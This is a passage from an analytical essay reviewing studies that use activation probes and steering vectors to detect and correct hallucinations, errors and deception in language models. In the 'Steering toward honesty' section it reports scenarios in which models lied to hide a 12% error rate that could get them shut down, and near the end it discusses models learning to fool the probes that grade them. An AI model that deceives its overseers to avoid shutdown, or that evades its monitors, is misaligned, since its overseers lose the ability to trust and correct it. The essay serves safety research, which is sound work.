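More selective steering may do better. *Mixture-of-Steering Vectors (MoSV)* groups hallucinations into several types, makes a vector for each, and trains a small program to choose among them for each prompt. It reports raising accuracy from a starting 19.7% on 10,615 factual questions. Answers count as correct only if they exactly match the right answer, so made-up facts can't raise the score.

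### Steering toward honesty

*Caught and Corrected*, a self-published post by Glover about work at the company CapSen AI, reports much larger effects. The experiments put four models in 48 scenarios where they had a reason to hide something. In one, an agent has to report its own error rate of 12%, and a rate above 5% could get it shut down. The models often lied, although nothing in the original prompts told them to.

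Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, graded about 6,900 answers for deception. Glover took the difference between the average activations for honest and deceptive answers as a single direction, and used it both to detect deception and to steer against it. The probe detected deception with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.97. Glover calculated this within each scenario, so the probe couldn't score well by identifying which scenarios tended to produce lies. A probe that read only the end of the prompt performed near chance, and one based on the length of the answer did poorly.

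For steering, Glover added an explicit order to keep the problem hidden, which left the share of honest answers at 0% to 7%. Steering raised that share to 77% to 99%. Adding a sentence that asked the model to answer honestly produced honest answers only 1% to 11% of the time, so a simple prompt could not have done the same job.

The post proposes a system that would steer only when the probe detects deception, but the reported experiments steer without this trigger. Because the probe reads the answer itself, a live system would have to let the model write at least part of a lie before steering. The post describes no test of what happens when a false alarm causes the system to steer an honest answer, and no comparison with a random vector.

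One example suggests why false alarms matter. A sales assistant has information that a battery has a confirmed defect and loses about 40% of its capacity in six months. After steering, it told the customer that the battery "degrades completely" and that the defect was "unfixable". The grader scored this reply as 0% deceptive, although it goes well beyond the facts. The same model graded both the training examples and the results, so the method may partly produce what that model scores as honest.

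The steering also worked only within narrow limits. Glover could detect deception in 17 to 60 layers, depending on the model, but could steer against it in only 3 to 9. Steering too strongly made the smallest model repeat phrases about needing to cover something up.

### Recovering from steering

A model sometimes recovers from steering by itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics while boosting an unrelated SAE feature on every token the models wrote. The researchers set the strength of the boost so that a typical first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation, though with a stray reference to optics.

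Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of trials and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models recovered in fewer than 1% of trials. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. The count includes only restarts that the model put into words, so it leaves out any recoveries the model didn't mention.

The researchers then added a prompt telling the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. Restarts rose sharply, to 31.7% of trials, and recoveries rose to 14.8%. About half of the restarts still succeeded (47%, compared with 51% without the prompt).

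To test whether the model was detecting the change in its activations, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic text to the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% with steering, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. Reading its own off-topic text was therefore enough to make the model start again.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. The researchers steered the model as it continued from different starting points, and scored how relevant its writing was. The average score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage as long as the correction, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Having relevant text to continue therefore explains only about half of the improvement. The rest may be because the correction was more helpful text to continue from, or because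 the model was counteracting the steering internally.

These experiments tested only irrelevant content, which is closer to a placebo readout than to a plausible false one. An injected "harbour" might send the answer visibly off-topic, which the model could notice, whereas an injected "ant" would lead to a sensible-looking answer about legs. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that a model can't tell helpful steering from harmful, so it could resist a correction in the same way.

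### When the written content is false, and when it is true

The J-lens swaps give the clearest evidence about false content, because they changed the answer even though the question still described an animal that spins webs. A model is also unlikely to catch the change by examining itself, since even Opus 4.1 detected and named only about a fifth of injected concepts under the best conditions.

The harm a false detail does also depends on how a system writes it into the activations. Most claims in the released NLAs' descriptions lack support in the source text, but a single false detail barely changes the reconstructed vector, so it might have little effect if the system used the whole description. If the system instead isolated the detail by subtracting one description's vector from another's and then scaled up the difference, the same error could push the model strongly toward a wrong answer.

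Writing back true content has a different problem, because it can strengthen a mistake the model has already made. If the model has mistaken the animal for an ant, the true readout of its internal state is "ant". The correction, "spider", doesn't describe that state, so it has to come from somewhere else, though a readout can help locate the mistake.

Sometimes the information a model needs is already in its context. In Glover's scenarios, the agent had seen the 12% error rate, so steering it toward honesty in general was enough to make it disclose the rate. In the maths problems, the models had not yet worked out the right answer, and subtracting an error direction did not supply the missing steps.

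## Systems that use a readout to trigger, choose or train corrections

A program can use a readout to decide when to ask a model for another attempt or which of several attempts to keep, so the model doesn't have to interpret the readout. The program may still send the model some text in response to the readout, and the harm a false readout does depends partly on that text.

### Finding and repairing false claims

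The system that Prasad and colleagues built to correct hallucinations uses readouts in all three ways. It runs on Gemma 3 12B, which writes long factual answers on subjects such as law and medicine. The steps are:

1. A probe reads the activations and marks out each checkable claim, such as a name, date or citation.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination. The program acts on the first claim that scores 0.7 or more.
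3. In a separate context, the program asks the model to maintain, retract or correct the claim in a short reply.
4. In the best-performing version, the model writes 32 replies. The program finds the most common of the three actions and keeps the highest-scoring reply of that type. One probe grades retractions and another grades corrections.
5. The program inserts the reply into the answer as the model writes it, or stores it.

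The prompt in step 3 instructs the model to act as a fact checker reviewing a student's answer and to maintain a claim only if it is certain. It quotes the claim and says that another grader flagged it as possibly hallucinated, but doesn't mention a probe or give the score.

An inserted reply reads like a self-correction. For example, after the model cited a 1984 book by Leslie Valiant called *Machine Learning*, the inserted reply began "actually, let me check that", followed by an explanation that no book of that title was known and that Valiant had published this work in research papers.

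The table gives the average number of hallucinations per answer, calculated from the published results of three runs. The third column excludes hallucinations that a reply corrected or retracted, and counts one more for each true claim that the model changed.

| Set-up | In the text | After counting replies | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | 17.5 | 0% |
| Original model, replies inserted | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
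| Trained model, replies stored | 15.8 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, replies inserted | 9.7 | 7.6 | 57% |
| Trained model, best of 32 replies inserted | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58% |

Prasad and colleagues divide the 58% reduction in hallucinations into three parts. Training accounts for 10 points, because the trained model hallucinated less even without any replies. The replies themselves account for 13 points, and the other 35 come from the model hallucinating less in the text it wrote after a reply.

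That largest part could be mostly a format effect. The original model's replies resolved only about 21% of the hallucinations that the probes caught, yet inserting them reduced hallucinations in the text by 26%. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the replies teach the model to be more cautious as it continues. If so, replies inserted after randomly chosen claims might work almost as well, but the study has no such placebo. (The answers did contain slightly fewer claims, but not nearly enough to explain the drop.)

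The choice among replies provides better evidence that the content of the readout matters. The original model wrote 256 replies to each flagged claim. The replies that the probes chose resolved 34% of the hallucinations caught, compared with 22% when the model chose by rating its own replies from 1 to 10, and 17% for a single reply. The activations therefore contained information about reply quality that the model's ratings did not. But in the full system, choosing the best of 32 replies raised the reduction in hallucinations only from 57% to 58%.

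To measure these results independently of the probes, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check the claims in answers to 999 test questions, and had it grade the replies. But Gemini had also produced the labels used to train the probes, so any claims it consistently misjudges could make the system look better than it is. The researchers also checked over 500 examples by hand but don't report how often they agreed with Gemini.

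The count of resolved hallucinations is also a generous measure of the system's success, because it includes retractions as well as corrections. When the probes caught a hallucination, the trained model corrected it 22% of the time, retracted it without supplying the right fact 36% of the time and mishandled it the other 42%.

### When the flag is wrong

About 15% of the flags on the trained model's answers were false alarms. The model stood by 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged before training, but almost none after it.

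This probably happened because a reply that maintained a claim earned no reward. Majority voting had a similar effect without any training. When the original model wrote 32 replies and the program followed the most common action, only 2% to 4% of the wrongly flagged claims were maintained.

A false readout can therefore still do harm when the score is hidden from the model. When the probe wrongly flags a true claim, telling the model that a grader flagged it amounts to giving a false readout in words, and the trained model withdraws the claim almost every time. The model may not be persuaded that the claim is false, since the prompt includes an instruction to withdraw anything it isn't certain of and training rewards it for doing so. But the user still loses a correct fact, as could happen if the program had pasted the probe's score into the prompt.

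An inserted retraction can also derail the rest of the answer. In one example, the model was describing *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, when the system inserted a retraction saying that the model wasn't familiar with any case of that name. The model then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written. Prasad and colleagues found derailments like this in about 3% of answers.

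### Choosing among branches of reasoning

A program can also act on a readout without sending the model a message. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* tests this on multi-step arithmetic problems. The researchers planted an error in an earlier step, such as 3 + 3 in place of 3 × 3, and a probe on the model's activations detected it with an AUROC above 0.98.

They compared three ways of responding to the probe. The table gives the results for 65 problems on Qwen2.5-3B.

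| Response | What the model sees | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a recheck | The existing steps and a fixed instruction to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the earlier step | A newly written version of that step, with no message | 21 | 16 |
| Choose among branches | The existing steps, with no message | 4 | 1 |

The program can also choose among branches. The model writes several versions of the next step, usually four, and the program keeps the one whose activations look least like those of a corrupted solution. On Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four wrong answers and broke no correct ones. The researchers prefer this method because it broke the fewest correct answers, although on Qwen it had a net gain of three answers, compared with five for replacing the earlier step. These numbers are too small to show which method is better.

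The study didn't compare the probe with the models' stated confidence as a way to choose a branch. When asked how confident they were, the models answered almost entirely at the two ends of the scale, and the error rates at both ends were similar. Stated confidence would therefore probably be a poor guide, but that doesn't show that the probe is a good one. Picking a branch at random might also correct a few answers, and the study didn't test that either.

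Two results suggest the benefit would be small. The standard models answered only 23% to 31% of problems correctly even without a planted error, so many of their failures had other causes. The probe was no better than chance at predicting whether a planted error would lead to a wrong final answer, so the branch that looks least corrupted may be no more likely than the others to lead to the right one.

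When a program uses a false readout to choose a branch, it may keep one that contains a mistake. The model continues from that branch, so the mistake can affect everything that follows, even though the readout gives the model no misleading message.

### Finding the step that failed

Choosing a better branch only helps if the program intervenes in the right place. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes can find that place in long solutions to hard maths problems. The tests used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and did not feed the probes' outputs back to the models.

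To find out why a solution had failed, they cut it off at various points and had the model finish it several times from each. This gave three kinds of failure:

- **Out of reach:** the model almost never succeeded, even from the start.
- **Near miss:** the model could still succeed from every point tested, or from a later one.
- **Fatal step:** the model could succeed until a particular step, but almost never afterwards.

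Different kinds of failure need different responses. After a near miss, another attempt may be enough. After a fatal step, the program could return to the point just before it. If the problem is beyond the model's ability, further attempts mostly waste computation.

Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 on the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.77 for a classifier using only text features, such as how often the model backtracked. At a cutoff of 0.5, the probe failed to flag 47% of near misses and 81% of solutions with a fatal step. A program that relied on it would therefore leave most solutions with a fatal step uncorrected.

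A second probe, trained differently on the same activations, ranked the two groups in the opposite order. The first probe scored a solution with a fatal step higher than a near miss 76% of the time, while the second did so 40% of the time. A program could therefore classify the same internal state as either kind of failure, depending on how the probe was trained.

Locating the fatal step was harder still. The researchers compared their probes with a rule that uses only the solution's length to pick a step near the end, where most fatal steps occur. On the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of 10 runs. Averaging five such probes beat it, but under only one of two training settings. On the larger model, the researchers tested only a probe trained to estimate the chance of success from each point, and it did worse than the rule in all five runs.

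This is difficult partly because whether a step is fatal depends on what the model writes afterwards, which a probe can't read in advance. The results also cover only certain probes, layers and labels. Asking for a revision at the flagged step, as Sun and colleagues do, may suit short arithmetic better because each step has its own correct result.

### Teaching a model to state a probe's confidence

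A readout can also improve the confidence a model states without changing its answers. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained models to state the confidence that a probe would assign. The probe reads the activation between the written reasoning and the answer. On trivia questions, the probe's expected calibration error for Qwen3-14B was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence.

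The researchers had the model answer each training question 20 times, and a program replaced the confidence figures in its responses with the probe's scores. In one response, the model named York instead of Glasgow as the UK's first European City of Culture and said it was 85% confident. The program changed both mentions of 85 to 66 and left the rest alone. Another model then removed responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number. The researchers trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

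The trained model, or student, receives only the question and the usual instructions when it answers. On three other sets of factual questions, its calibration error was 0.113, down from 0.542 for the original model. Assigning each response the average probe score for its question lowered the error to 0.099.

Most of this improvement came from the probe's confidence figures. A control student, trained in the same way but on responses with the original figures, had an error of 0.522, compared with 0.129 for a student trained on responses with the probe's figures. The student with an error of 0.113 was also trained with extra weight on the confidence figure. All three students had an accuracy of about 28%, so the probe's scores made the models better at stating their confidence but not at answering.

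The probe was also poor at choosing among several answers to the same question. When Xi and colleagues used it to pick the highest-scoring answer, it did about as well as taking the most common answer, and much worse than a perfect selector. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers to the same question was only 0.650 on Qwen. The probe mostly distinguished questions the model could answer from questions it couldn't.

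This could also explain why, in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, choosing the maths solution with the lowest error score did worse than a majority vote. Prasad and colleagues had more success choosing among replies, perhaps because bad replies often had faults that a probe could learn to recognise, such as retracting the wrong part of a claim.

### What training does to errors and to the probe

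A student also learns the mistakes in its training signal. For comparison, Xi and colleagues trained one student to state how often the original model had given the same answer. On 13.4% of the questions, this frequency was far below the probe's score and underestimated the model's accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the student repeated the error. Students trained on probe scores learn the probe's errors too. On multiple-choice questions where the original model chose the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, the probe's score still averaged 0.67, and the confidence of the student trained on it also stayed high.

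Developers can replace a faulty probe in a live system, but removing its errors from a model's weights would probably take more training. In an earlier version of their project, Prasad and colleagues rewarded the model according to its own written ratings of its replies, and it ended up hallucinating more. They blame the ratings, which were poor at telling good replies from bad ones. They didn't repeat this expensive experiment with the final method.

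Training can also make a probe less reliable if the model learns to fool it. Prasad and colleagues found little sign of this after 360 training steps. The share of caught hallucinations that a single reply resolved rose from 17% to 52%, as judged by Gemini rather than the probes. The detection probes also caught about as many hallucinations as before (61%, compared with 62%), but the model had little reason to evade them because the reward didn't include their scores. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that with longer training the model could still learn to fool the probes that grade its replies.

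The method of Xi and colleagues is less likely to train the student to produce misleading probe scores, because the probe is applied to the original model's responses before training and its scores are never used to reward the student. But the student learns its stated confidence from the probe, so when both are high for the same answer, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right than it would be if they were independent.
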